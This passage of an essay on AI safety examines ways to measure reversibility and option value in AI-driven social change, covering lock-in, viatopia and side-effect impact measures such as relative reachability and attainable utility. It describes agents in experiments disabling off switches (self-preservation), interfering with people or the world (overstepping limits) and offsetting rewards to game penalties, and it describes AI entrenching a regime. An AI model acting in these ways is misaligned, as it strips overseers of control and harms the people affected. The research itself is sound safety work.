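# Measuring reversibility and option value in AI-driven social change

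## What does keeping options open mean when nobody has specified the good future?

Reversibility and option value are two ways of judging a change without knowing where it ought to lead. Reversibility is how likely people are to be able to undo the change, how quickly they could do it and at what expense. Option value is the value of being able to choose later, after learning more, instead of committing now. Economists and art conservators have used such ideas for decades, and some people now hope to apply them to artificial intelligence. If very capable AI systems reshape laws, markets and institutions, people might judge the safety of those changes by asking whether they could still undo them and whether many different futures remain possible.

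Suppose an AI system advises a government to merge its courts, replace its income tax and let software run its schools, and then carries out the plan. The officials overseeing it can check that it did what it announced and that nobody broke the law, but not whether the country has moved towards the right end state, because they haven't agreed on what that is. Even William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

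MacAskill expects people to give up decisions gradually. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he described AI systems advising heads of state and acting as everyone's closest confidant, with people handing over more choices as their trust grows. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) attributes the same drift to incentives, because institutions have strong reasons to route more decisions through AI once decisions take little effort to generate. The paper treats proving that a model is correct in every context as an increasingly hopeless aim. It proposes that overseers instead ask whether irreversible power stays behind procedural and technical thresholds. Whether they should accept that substitute depends on why open options are worth having.

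### Viatopia

MacAskill's answer starts from viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still know that a good education keeps options open, and lost hikers can know that they should climb to where they can see the terrain.

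MacAskill contrasts this with two other attitudes. Utopianism is the view that people should work out the ideal end state and head for it. Its record is bad, since people in every generation have been confident they knew the perfect society, and their descendants have found the errors obvious. Protopianism is the view that people should set aside the big picture and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. The word comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, and the idea is roughly what Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill likens it to a hill-climbing algorithm, which always takes the next step up and so may never reach the highest hill. He sees a lot in its favour, but thinks it fails when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects during the transition to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain). For example, society could speed AI up to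 cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and coordination. A rule of fixing urgent problems first either doesn't settle that choice or favours the short-term gain.

His provisional list of what a viatopia might contain has two parts. The first adapts John Rawls's "primary goods", things that rational people want whatever else they want, to whole societies. These goods are material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. The second part lists conditions for steering society well, starting with "preserving optionality", which means keeping a wide variety of futures possible. The others are reflection on values, deliberation in which better arguments win, decision processes that help people realise what they value, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures.

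The case for optionality rests on the utopians' record, which suggests that people today are probably wrong about the ideal society too. If so, they should want a society that can still change direction when somebody notices the mistake. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) had already called it a great mistake to commit now to a particular vision. His practical suggestions mostly aim to prevent or postpone events that would force civilisation onto one path: stopping autocracies from entrenching themselves with AI, delaying decisions about who owns resources in space, making new global institutions explicitly temporary, and slowing AI progress when it is fastest.

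Openness is still only a means. In a footnote, MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a more exact definition: a viatopia is a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, and the probabilities are those of a highly intelligent, well-informed observer. If V is the value of a society's whole history and V* the value of a best feasible one, the condition is

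E[V | present state of society] ≥ 0.5 × V*.

The number of open futures plays no part in this test. A society that had closed off everything except one best feasible future would pass easily. A society with ten equally likely futures, one worth V* and nine worth a tenth of that, has an expected value of 0.19 V*, so it fails even though all ten are open. If its members could find out which future was the good one and then choose it, the expected value would rise to V*. Open futures are therefore worth much more to people who can learn which ones are good and steer toward them than to people who will end up in one at random.

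The last item on MacAskill's list is structures that are hard to overturn, so he doesn't want everything to stay easy to undo. In the conversation with Wiblin, he compared viatopia to the US Constitutional Convention, which he said locked in a process for deliberating and experimenting but left the outcome open.

Commenting on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Wei Dai added that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so a society cannot simply arrange for the better ones to win. Both objections seem right about much of the list. They have less force against optionality, because people don't have to agree on the good life to find out whether a parliament can still repeal a law or a rival party can still win an election. This makes optionality appealing to measure, provided the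 terms have sound definitions.

### States, reversibility and option value

A change can be undone if the world can return to an earlier state, where a state is a description of the world at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the organisation's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest that farmers clear and a secondary forest later replaces. The new forest may look just like the old one but has different ecological features. The country has returned to its earlier state if the description is "land under trees", but not if the description lists the species. At full detail, the world never returns to an earlier state, so every claim that a change is reversible depends on a decision about which differences count.

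Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, complained that the literature defined reversibility poorly, and proposed "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Where a change falls depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and how far a substitute will do. The last of these raises the forest problem again, because somebody has to decide how much weight to give to recovering the identical thing and how much to recovering something that works as well. Once they have decided, revocability can be measured as a cost that varies over time.

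Measures of reversibility should also count partial reversal. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm gives the example of flour spilled on a kitchen floor. Most of it is easy to clean up, but the last particle is virtually impossible to find, so the chance of a 100% clean-up is a poor measure of how reversible the spill was.

Stopping a change is also different from undoing it. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) draws two conditions for reversibility from the histories of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. A society must be able to stop developing and deploying the technology, and it must be able to undo the unwanted outcomes, whether material, institutional or symbolic. A country that closes its reactors can meet the first condition but fail the second, because it still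 has radioactive waste to manage for 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Similarly, if the officials in the example above switch off the AI system that merged the courts, they do not bring back the old courts or the judges who retired.

Option value looks forward instead of back. The OECD chapter explains the economic version through three ingredients: uncertainty about what a choice will bring, a commitment that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn by waiting. Without the chance to learn, delay gains nothing. (Economists use "option value" for several related quantities; here it keeps the plain sense of the opening paragraph.)

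A change can be easy to reverse and still leave people few good choices, or be irreversible and give them many. Suppose a government puts a town under curfew and also teaches all the adults there to read. It could easily lift the curfew tonight, but until it does, the residents can do very little. The government can't undo the reading lessons, but they open up jobs, books and ballots that were out of reach before. MacAskill's teenager likewise gains choices from an education that can't be undone.

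Art conservators met this distinction in practice. *Criteria for Treatment* (Appelbaum, 1987) reconsidered the profession's principle that conservators should be able to reverse whatever they do to an object. Appelbaum argued that even for irreversible treatments, they should consider "re-treatability", or whether later conservators will be able to treat the object again.

Alternatives are no use to people who cannot act on them. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of countries' control over the AI they depend on, uses "retained option value" for the practical scope to change course after committing resources, for instance by moving to another provider or going back to a lower-technology process. It treats the authority to make the change as separate. An advisory panel may find every fault in a system but change nothing if its findings never reach whoever controls the contracts.

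### Cannot, too costly, will not

The evidence needed to show that a social change is irreversible depends on whether "irreversible" means that society cannot go back, that going back would require too much sacrifice, or that those in power will not go back.

The clearest kind of irreversible change, and probably the rarest, is one that cannot be undone. MacAskill mentions the mathematical version, an absorbing state in a Markov process. In such a process, the world moves between states with given probabilities, and once it enters an absorbing state, the probability of leaving is zero. The usual real-world example is the extinction of a species, though the OECD chapter acknowledges that somebody may one day recreate the lost animal.

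"Too costly" covers far more. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models what happens to a human skill when people delegate it to AI. The rate of relearning is multiplied by the skill that remains, so people with almost none left recover extremely slowly. In the model, a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to get the skill back. Nobody has observed this, and the paper offers slow recovery after the removal of AI as a prediction to test. Still, the model shows how a change can be reversible in principle but take longer to reverse than anyone alive will live. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, call this sort of dependence "AI lock-in", a different use of "lock-in" from the one below.

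Lock-in is hard to define when rulers could change society but will not. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, points out that defining lock-in as a state society is unable to leave excludes rulers who shape society in a certain way and continue to do so, even though they could change their minds. He counts such cases among the central ones that the term should cover.

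One of his scenarios shows that inability has little to do with it. A dominant power trains an AGI, an AI with general abilities at human level or above, to enforce a constitution. It gives the AGI authority over military and police robots, stores copies in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that later versions have kept its goals. Before doing any of this, the rulers could easily have chosen otherwise, and they might even leave themselves a way to amend the constitution. In another scenario, the rulers design the next generation of citizens to approve of the regime, so the regime needs neither surveillance nor force. An inspector who asked only whether these citizens could change their society if they tried might well conclude that they could.

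### Lock-in as a loss of likely futures

MacAskill argues that defining a locked-in state as one that will very probably persist is both too loose and too strict. If described coarsely enough, a pleasant society that happened to last for thousands of years would count, though few people would call it locked in. A society stuck forever in cycles of boom and bust might not count, because its state keeps changing. Some events also determine the long-run outcome without preventing change in the meantime. For example, if either the United States or China became the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence, its form of government might change many times, but which country had become dominant could still matter enormously.

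He thinks the best definition is the one in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities". *AGI and Lock-in* singles out global value lock-in. Before this happens, many different values might end up guiding powerful actors. Afterwards, all such actors hold values from a much narrower set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

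This definition covers all three senses of "irreversible", because a future becomes improbable whether people cannot reach it, cannot afford it or do not want it. But applying it requires estimating probabilities for the distant future, including what powerful people will want. Uncertainty can also shrink because an observer has learned something, even though what was going to happen has not changed, and a careless reader of the definition would record that as a lock-in event. The definition also sets no threshold for "notable" or "significantly". Lock-in in this sense need not be bad, since a permanent end to slavery would qualify.

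MacAskill accepts that there is no bright line, and treats lock-in as a large amount of a more basic property, persistent path-dependence. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily not have happened, should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of the long-run future. The first condition helps with the problem of the learning observer because it concerns whether events could have gone another way. MacAskill thinks such effects are likely enough that he expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century.

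### What a safety signal would have to do

A definition is useful to the officials with the merged courts only if it gives them a signal they can act on before the damage is done. Forethought describes a case in which visible evidence could come too late. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their position for only ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and the twenty to make another forty likely, until their power is permanent. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and infers that the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control. An overseer would find nothing permanent in the first year, and one who waited for proof that the change was irreversible would get it decades too late to act on it.

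The signal must also respond to what matters. Most differences between states of the world matter to nobody, and a signal that weighted them all equally would react about as strongly to repainted government offices as to a cancelled election. It also matters whose options they are. MacAskill grants that under a global dictatorship the range of possible futures could in principle stay wide, since the dictator might later give up power or reconsider. A simple count of possible futures might therefore barely change when one person took control of all of them. Mathers complained in his comments that the viatopia essay didn't mention concentrated power, although *Better Futures* puts preventing autocracy first among the ways to keep options open.

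Officials can check some signs of reversibility in the first year, such as the text of a repeal clause, the number of rival suppliers, or the price of switching back. But they care about whether people decades later will be able to choose a better society, and will want to, and evidence on that comes in slowly.

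## How can the loss of reachable states be turned into a number?

Researchers who train AI agents faced a small version of the officials' difficulty years ago. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. If designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it learns to knock over a vase that stands on the shortest path. The designers could add penalties for broken vases, broken lamps and injured cats, but they could never list every kind of damage. Researchers call this the side-effect problem.

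Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a single penalty that could replace the list. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact, so a penalty for lost states would cover vases, lamps and cats without naming them. At each step, their agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state).

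Researchers compare the current state with a baseline state. The number d measures how far the current state falls short of the baseline, and β is the weight given to that shortfall. A number like d is called an impact measure.

The team chose a penalty over a ban because some tasks require irreversible acts. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, so a ban would prevent it from cooking one. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the penalty for breaking the vase is greater than the benefit of saving a second or two by walking through it.

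### Reachability, and the states that go missing

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N].

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the expected value, and "max" means the agent follows the best policy (rule for choosing actions) for reaching y. The discount factor γ is at most 1. If a step is a year and γ is 0.9, a state the agent is certain to reach in five years has a reachability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A state it can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

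R measures how likely and how fast a reversal is but, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, ignores any burden other than time. Combining likelihood and speed in one number can also give the same score to situations that few governments would call equally reversible. With γ at 0.9, a certain return in ten years scores 0.35, and so does a 39% chance of returning next year with no chance afterwards.

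The simplest penalty based on R is unreachability:

1 − R(current; baseline).

The penalty is 0 if the agent is already in the baseline state and 1 if it can never get back there. Since 1 is the maximum, the penalty is the same for irreversibly breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. It therefore gives an agent whose task requires one irreversible act no reason to avoid others.

Relative reachability, the team's alternative, looks at every state instead of just the baseline:

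average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

The loss for each state s is how reachable s would have been from the baseline minus how reachable it is now, or zero if s has become easier to reach.

Suppose the officials with the merged courts recognise only four arrangements: the old separate courts, a merged court with human judges, a merged court in which software drafts the rulings, and a court that is all software. From the old courts, the country could reach all four, counting the one it is already in. Let γ be 1, and suppose nobody can restore the old courts once the judges have retired. If the country merges its courts but keeps human judges, it can still reach three arrangements. If it goes straight to software-drafted rulings and its lawyers forget how to write their own, it can reach only two.

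Both reforms score 1 on unreachability, because neither allows a return to the old courts. The relative reachability penalty is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25 for the first reform and (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5 for the second.

A simple count of reachable states would also distinguish these two reforms, but it stays the same when an action makes one state unreachable and another reachable. Relative reachability still counts the loss. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection to empowerment, an older measure of how reliably an agent can reach many different states.

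Relative reachability has a quirk of its own, because each additional loss adds less to the penalty. In a small example from the same paper, a room holds two vases, so there are four states. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach and scores 0.5. By the same formula, breaking both scores 0.75, and breaking k vases scores 1 − (1/2)^k, however many are in the room. The first broken vase adds half of the maximum penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001, so the measure distinguishes breaking one vase from breaking a hundred but barely distinguishes ten from a hundred.

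The score is the same for any independent yes-or-no feature of a society. If the list of states includes every combination of features, permanently losing the ability to change the colour of government offices scores 0.5, the same as permanently losing the ability to hold elections.

### Compared with what?

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, which works well if only the agent changes the world. When other people do irreversible things, such as eating lunch, they also make that state harder to reach, so the agent can reduce its penalty by stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

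An inaction baseline avoids that by using the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Lunch disappears in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. But suppose the agent's task is to stop a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. In the inaction world, the vase breaks. After the rescue, the agent is still penalized for the difference between the two worlds, and it can end the penalty by collecting its reward and putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing the intended benefit of a task in this way is called offsetting.

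The third option, stepwise inaction, uses as its baseline the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. After the rescue, the baseline includes an intact vase, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tower, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, its fall is part of the baseline. The researchers therefore simulate the world where the agent acted and the world where it didn't, keep the agent idle in both from then on, and compare what happens.

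### The gridworld experiments

The team tested combinations of these choices in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In each, a simple learning agent practised for 10,000 episodes, and the team averaged the results over 20 runs. They tried discounted (γ = 0.99) and undiscounted versions, and versions of relative reachability that penalise gains in reachability as well as losses. They also tested attainable utility, which compares how well an agent could do at various goals. It failed in broadly the same cases as relative reachability.

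| Environment | Design | Which reachability penalties failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sushi | The agent walks to a goal while a belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. It should leave the sushi alone. | Relative reachability with the starting-state baseline |
| Vase | The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt. It should then leave the vase off. | With the inaction baseline: discounted unreachability, discounted relative reachability, and any version that also penalises gains |
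| Box | A box blocks the way. The shortest route pushes it into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. | Unreachability with all three baselines |
| Survival | The agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reaches its goal. | With the inaction baseline: relative reachability that penalises only losses |

Unreachability passed the Sushi test only because its penalty had no influence on the agent's behaviour. Whatever the agent did, it could never return to the exact starting state, so the penalty was always 1. In the Box world, moving the box in either direction also made the starting state unreachable, so the penalty gave the agent no reason to take the gentler route.

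The Survival result is a problem for using these measures in oversight. An off switch limits which states an agent can reach, so disabling it presumably counts as a gain, which a penalty on losses alone does not discourage. Penalising gains as well kept the agent from touching the switch, but the researchers point out that this also discourages the agent from making desirable changes.

Relative reachability with stepwise inaction performed best overall, as did its undiscounted, losses-only version with plain inaction. The evidence that either prevents damage is weaker than it appears from the table. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so those two worlds mainly test whether a penalty creates bad behaviour. Box was the main test of whether a penalty prevents a side effect.

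For each combination, the researchers also tried eight values of β and kept the one that performed best on a score hidden from the agent. Someone deploying a new system has no such score. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans describe the usual substitute, which is to start with β high enough that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent does something useful. They warn that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to behaving unsafely.

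### Future tasks

Relative reachability began as a formula that seemed to fit people's intuitions. Two years later, in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derived a very similar formula from a reason to care about side effects, which is that people will later want other things done in the same room. If the robot breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow.

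The method gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete an unknown future task, which is to reach a goal state drawn at random from all possible states. On its own, this bonus encourages interference. For example, the agent could gain by stopping a person from eating sushi, because eaten sushi can't be used in future tasks. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent, which starts the future task from the state the world would be in if the real agent had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. The real agent gets the bonus only once both agents have reached the goal. If they need n and n′ steps, the bonus for that goal is γ^max(n, n′).

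Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs two steps to reach a goal. If the real agent needs five, it gets 0.9⁵, or 0.59, instead of the 0.81 it would have got for matching the reference agent. If it needs only one step, it still gets 0.81. If the customer would have eaten the sushi by default, the reference agent never finishes any task involving the sushi, so the real agent gets nothing for rescuing it. When actions have certain outcomes, the shortfall for each goal equals the relative reachability loss for that state, so the two methods create the same incentives.

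The derivation also led to a definition of interference. If the agent gets no reward for any task, the default policy should be the best it can do, and an interference incentive exists if some other policy would earn more. The paper proves that the future-tasks method with a reference agent never creates such an incentive when the outcomes of actions are certain.

It also withdrew the earlier advice on baselines. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and wind will blow through the open door and knock over a vase. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, an open door and a broken vase are the default, so it has no reason to go back and close the door. It does have a reason if the baseline is inaction from the beginning, when the door was shut. Closing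 the door is a form of offsetting, but it is desirable here because it saves the vase.

In the experiments, the exact version of the method with a reference agent avoided interference in Sushi and every side effect in three other worlds. Without the reference agent, it interfered in Sushi by taking the sushi. A penalty for losing the ability to return to the starting state did no better than no penalty in the worlds where the task itself required something irreversible. The exact method ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle but still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no penalty.

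If the baseline is a world where the agent did nothing from the start, the agent may again put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is intact, instead of once for moving it. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. They consider this problem, called offsetting, unsolved.

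### From states to classes of action

These experiments are now six to eight years old, and researchers still use their ideas but haven't agreed on a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likens its performance measure to the do-nothing baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to set β. It builds on attainable utility but replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts while the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often the agent breaks its limits.

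Other recent work classifies actions instead of listing states, because today's agents send emails, edit databases and make payments, and nobody can list every state of the internet. Designers can still say, for each tool, whether its effects can be undone. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that an agent can only make up for (such as sending an email that then needs a correction), and those beyond repair. They define a task's reversibility ratio as the share of its available tools in the first two classes.

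The reasoning is still about reachability, because an irreversible act permanently shrinks the set of outcomes the agent can reach, however well it plans afterwards. But the ratio is crude because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. A task with nineteen harmless tools and one that wires money abroad has a ratio of 0.95, even if the agent wires money repeatedly.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores each proposed action between 0 and 1 by searching a hand-written list for steps that would undo it. The weakest step sets the score, and the system blocks any action that scores below 0.80. An action with one irreparable step scores 0, and so does an action with a hundred, so the score, like unreachability, doesn't reflect how much can't be undone. This matters less when the score is only used to allow or block an action. Adding the block raised average task reward in eight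 of eighteen combinations of AI model and simulated business and lowered it in most of the others. The largest gains were for weaker models handling airline bookings. Kang and colleagues caution that task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the block prevented.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found that undoing an agent's change can erase later work, a problem that matters well beyond software. They had an agent edit a file, made a second edit to represent a colleague's later work, then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original file exactly but erased the colleague's work every time. A procedure that removed only the agent's edit preserved the later work when it was in a different paragraph. When both edits touched the same line, the procedure stopped and left the file unchanged.

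Under the formula for R, the agent's edit is perfectly reversible because the saved copy lets the agent return to the baseline with certainty and almost at once, but the colleague would disagree. Returning to an earlier state fully undoes a change only if nobody has built on the change in the meantime. A government could restore a ten-year-old tax code word for word, but firms and families would have spent those ten years making plans around the new one.

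### Which states, and who weighs them?

A gridworld has a complete list of states, and an agent can learn which ones lead to which by trying them thousands of times. In the 2018 experiments, the agent assumed at first that no state could be reached from any other, and corrected this as it moved around. Researchers can't repeatedly abolish a country's courts to measure how often they are restored, so they have to estimate R for a society from a model or from other countries' histories.

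The list would also be enormous. Forty yes-or-no features of a society give about a trillion possible states, and calculating relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues suggested using a representative sample of states, and the agents in their 2020 paper used only ten future tasks at a time. Sampling makes the calculation possible, but someone still has to decide what to sample from.

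That decision can change the score even when the reform stays the same. In the courts example, merging the courts under human judges scored 0.25. Suppose an analyst splits "old separate courts" into three versions with different numbers of judges. The reform now closes three of six states and scores 0.5. If another analyst instead splits "all software" into three versions from different suppliers, the reform closes one of six states and scores 0.17. Anyone checking a claim that a reform kept options open would need to see the list of states as well as the score.

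In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna said that states should be described as coarsely as possible while still capturing the differences that people care about. She thought that a useful impact measure probably couldn't be neutral about values. This makes it less likely that people can judge change without agreeing on where society should end up, but it may still be possible. Monarchists and republicans can agree that the description should distinguish a monarchy from a republic, even though they disagree about which is better.

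Agreeing on weights is harder. Krakovna and colleagues proposed multiplying each state's loss by a weight, which might come from people's feedback. Without weights, losing a terrible state counts as much as losing a good one, so a treaty that made nuclear war impossible would be penalized for ruling out every future that contains such a war. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty for the total mass of waste it releases. The system may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

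Even a single tool can be hard to classify. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, reviewed the draft labels for 148 software tools and gave the same label in only 75 cases. The differences came partly from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders had seen the result, so Waghmare and Sufi don't treat them as an error rate. Those assumptions would be at least as contentious for a court system.

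One refinement in the 2018 paper fits society better than the basic formula. It gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target, and less credit the further that state is from the target. A replanted forest would then count as a partial recovery, as would a kitchen floor with a few grains of flour left on it. Choosing how to measure distance still means deciding how good a substitute has to be, but it makes that decision explicit.

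### A baseline for a society that is already changing

Suppose a government appoints an AI adviser, and over the next ten years voters abolish the upper house of parliament for reasons unrelated to the adviser. If the baseline is society as it was when the adviser was appointed, the adviser is penalized for the voters' change, and could have avoided the penalty by obstructing them. This is the sushi problem with higher stakes. Later in the AXRP interview, Krakovna warns that an agent with an interference incentive might seek control of its surroundings, to keep them stable and stop people from eliminating options. A penalty meant to keep options open could therefore encourage a form of lock-in.

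Comparing with a world where the adviser was never appointed avoids that, but nobody knows what that world would look like after ten years. Krakovna raised this problem for any agent that acts continuously, since the imaginary world drifts further from the real one over time and becomes less relevant. She mentioned resetting the baseline whenever the agent completes part of its task, but called the idea ad hoc. She also had no good general way to separate side effects from the welcome consequences of a task. If an AI system helps to cure a disease, for example, the people it saves will go on to do things they would never have done in the comparison world.

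Stepwise inaction needs a much shorter forecast, but it works only if doing nothing is a sensible option. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee over the seats counts as no loss by comparison. An AI system that runs a country's hospitals and payments is in a similar position. Stopping for a month would be a disaster, so almost anything else it did would look harmless.

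This gets worse as people come to depend on the system. *The enrichment paradox* modelled how skills that people delegate to AI could become very slow to recover. As those skills fade, the baseline, a society in which the AI does nothing, can reach fewer states. The formula subtracts current reachability from baseline reachability, so the measured loss from any given action falls or stays the same. An overseer could watch the measured loss decline year after year and conclude that the system was becoming safer, even though people were losing the ability to manage without it.

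Chance makes every baseline harder to use. The 2020 paper imagines a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and shouldn't break the vase the other nine times. To judge the agent fairly, an observer would have to know whether the person would have knocked over the vase that time. In a simulation, researchers can replay the same random events with and without the agent. The paper offers no way to do this in the real world, and its proof that the method avoids interference doesn't cover uncertain outcomes.

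Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing how likely each state is given what the agent did with how likely it would have been otherwise, instead of comparing single histories. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, by Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes a benchmark called SafeLife that scores agents in much this way. The agent moves around a board on which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules, so the board keeps changing on its own. After the agent finishes, the program runs the board for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square contains a cell of a given type. It does the same for a board that never had an agent, then calculates how much moving it would take to turn one record into the other. An agent that disturbs no existing cells scores 0, and one that destroys them all scores 1.

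SafeLife's method handles a changing world better than comparison with a single state does. The program can rerun the board without the agent, but a government would need forecasts of its society with and without the AI system, and the score could be no better than those forecasts. SafeLife also compares the states the two boards are likely to reach, which doesn't directly measure the states anyone could steer them to.

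Relative reachability measures what the agent, here the AI system, could bring about, because "max" in the formula for R refers to the best policy available to that system. If the system could reopen the old courts within a week, R for the old courts is close to 1, even if no judge, minister or voter could make it do so. The measure could therefore show no loss of options for a society whose people had lost all of their own.

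## How can the loss of what people are able to achieve be measured?

Most people value an arrangement of courts for what it lets them do, such as fight an eviction or enforce a contract. A measure of lost options could therefore compare how well somebody could pursue various goals before and after a change, instead of relying on a list of states. The measured loss would then be zero if a thousand states disappeared but a remaining one served the same goals equally well, though losing even one state could be a large loss if many goals depended on it.

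AI safety researchers first used this idea to limit how much an AI agent changes its own abilities, and later applied it to the abilities of the people around the agent.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) considers designers who expect to make mistakes in specifying a factory robot's reward, so they watch what the robot does and correct the reward when something goes wrong. The correction comes too late if the robot has already broken equipment that it would need for the right goal. The designers can't tell the robot to preserve its ability to achieve that goal, because they haven't managed to write the goal down. But broken equipment makes so many goals harder to achieve that checking even a random sample of them should reveal the damage.

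The resulting method, attainable utility preservation, scores each action as

task reward − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|) / (Σ Qᵢ(nothing)).

The sums run over a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never pursues. Qᵢ(action) is the agent's attainable utility for goal i, the total discounted reward it could collect if it took the action and then did its best at goal i. Qᵢ(nothing) is the same quantity if the agent first does nothing for one step, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose an idle robot could earn 10, 10 and 20 on three goals, but only 4, 10 and 14 after breaking a machine. The changes add up to 12, and dividing by the idle robot's total of 40 gives a penalty of 0.3λ.

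The formula counts gains as well as losses, so an agent can't disable its off switch for free.

Reversibility enters the formula indirectly, through a result that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) proved in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. If an agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, its attainable utility in the two states differs by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) for any goal with a reward between 0 and 1 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total discounted reward for a goal is at most 10. A change that the agent can undo in one step alters its attainable utility for any goal by at most 1, and one that takes five steps to undo alters it by at most 4.1. An agent that can quickly undo a change has therefore lost little ability, but a change that it can't undo doesn't necessarily cause a large loss, as with the reading lessons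 in the town under curfew.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

In 2019, the team tried the method in five gridworlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. Three of the gridworlds resembled the earlier box, off-switch and vase tests. In the other two, the agent had to reach a target without bumping into a person or stopping a pallet on its way to somebody. An agent with no penalty failed the box, person and off-switch worlds. Relative reachability again failed the off-switch and vase worlds. Attainable utility preservation passed all five when the agent had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. Five random goals were enough for it to pass the box world.

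This is weak evidence for measuring abilities instead of states, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five worlds too if it used their baseline and counted gains. The clearer advantage of attainable utility is that it takes less computation, since it needs one set of values per goal, while relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states.

SafeLife, the benchmark with growing and dying cell patterns, was a harder test, with billions of states instead of dozens. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number, and the goal was to make that number large, which has no value in itself. They also tried a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting board.

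| Task | Side effects, as a share of those caused with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty | The cruder penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build patterns on a still board | 28% | Higher | Also did well on side effects, but earned less |
| Remove patterns from a still board | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, but earned less |
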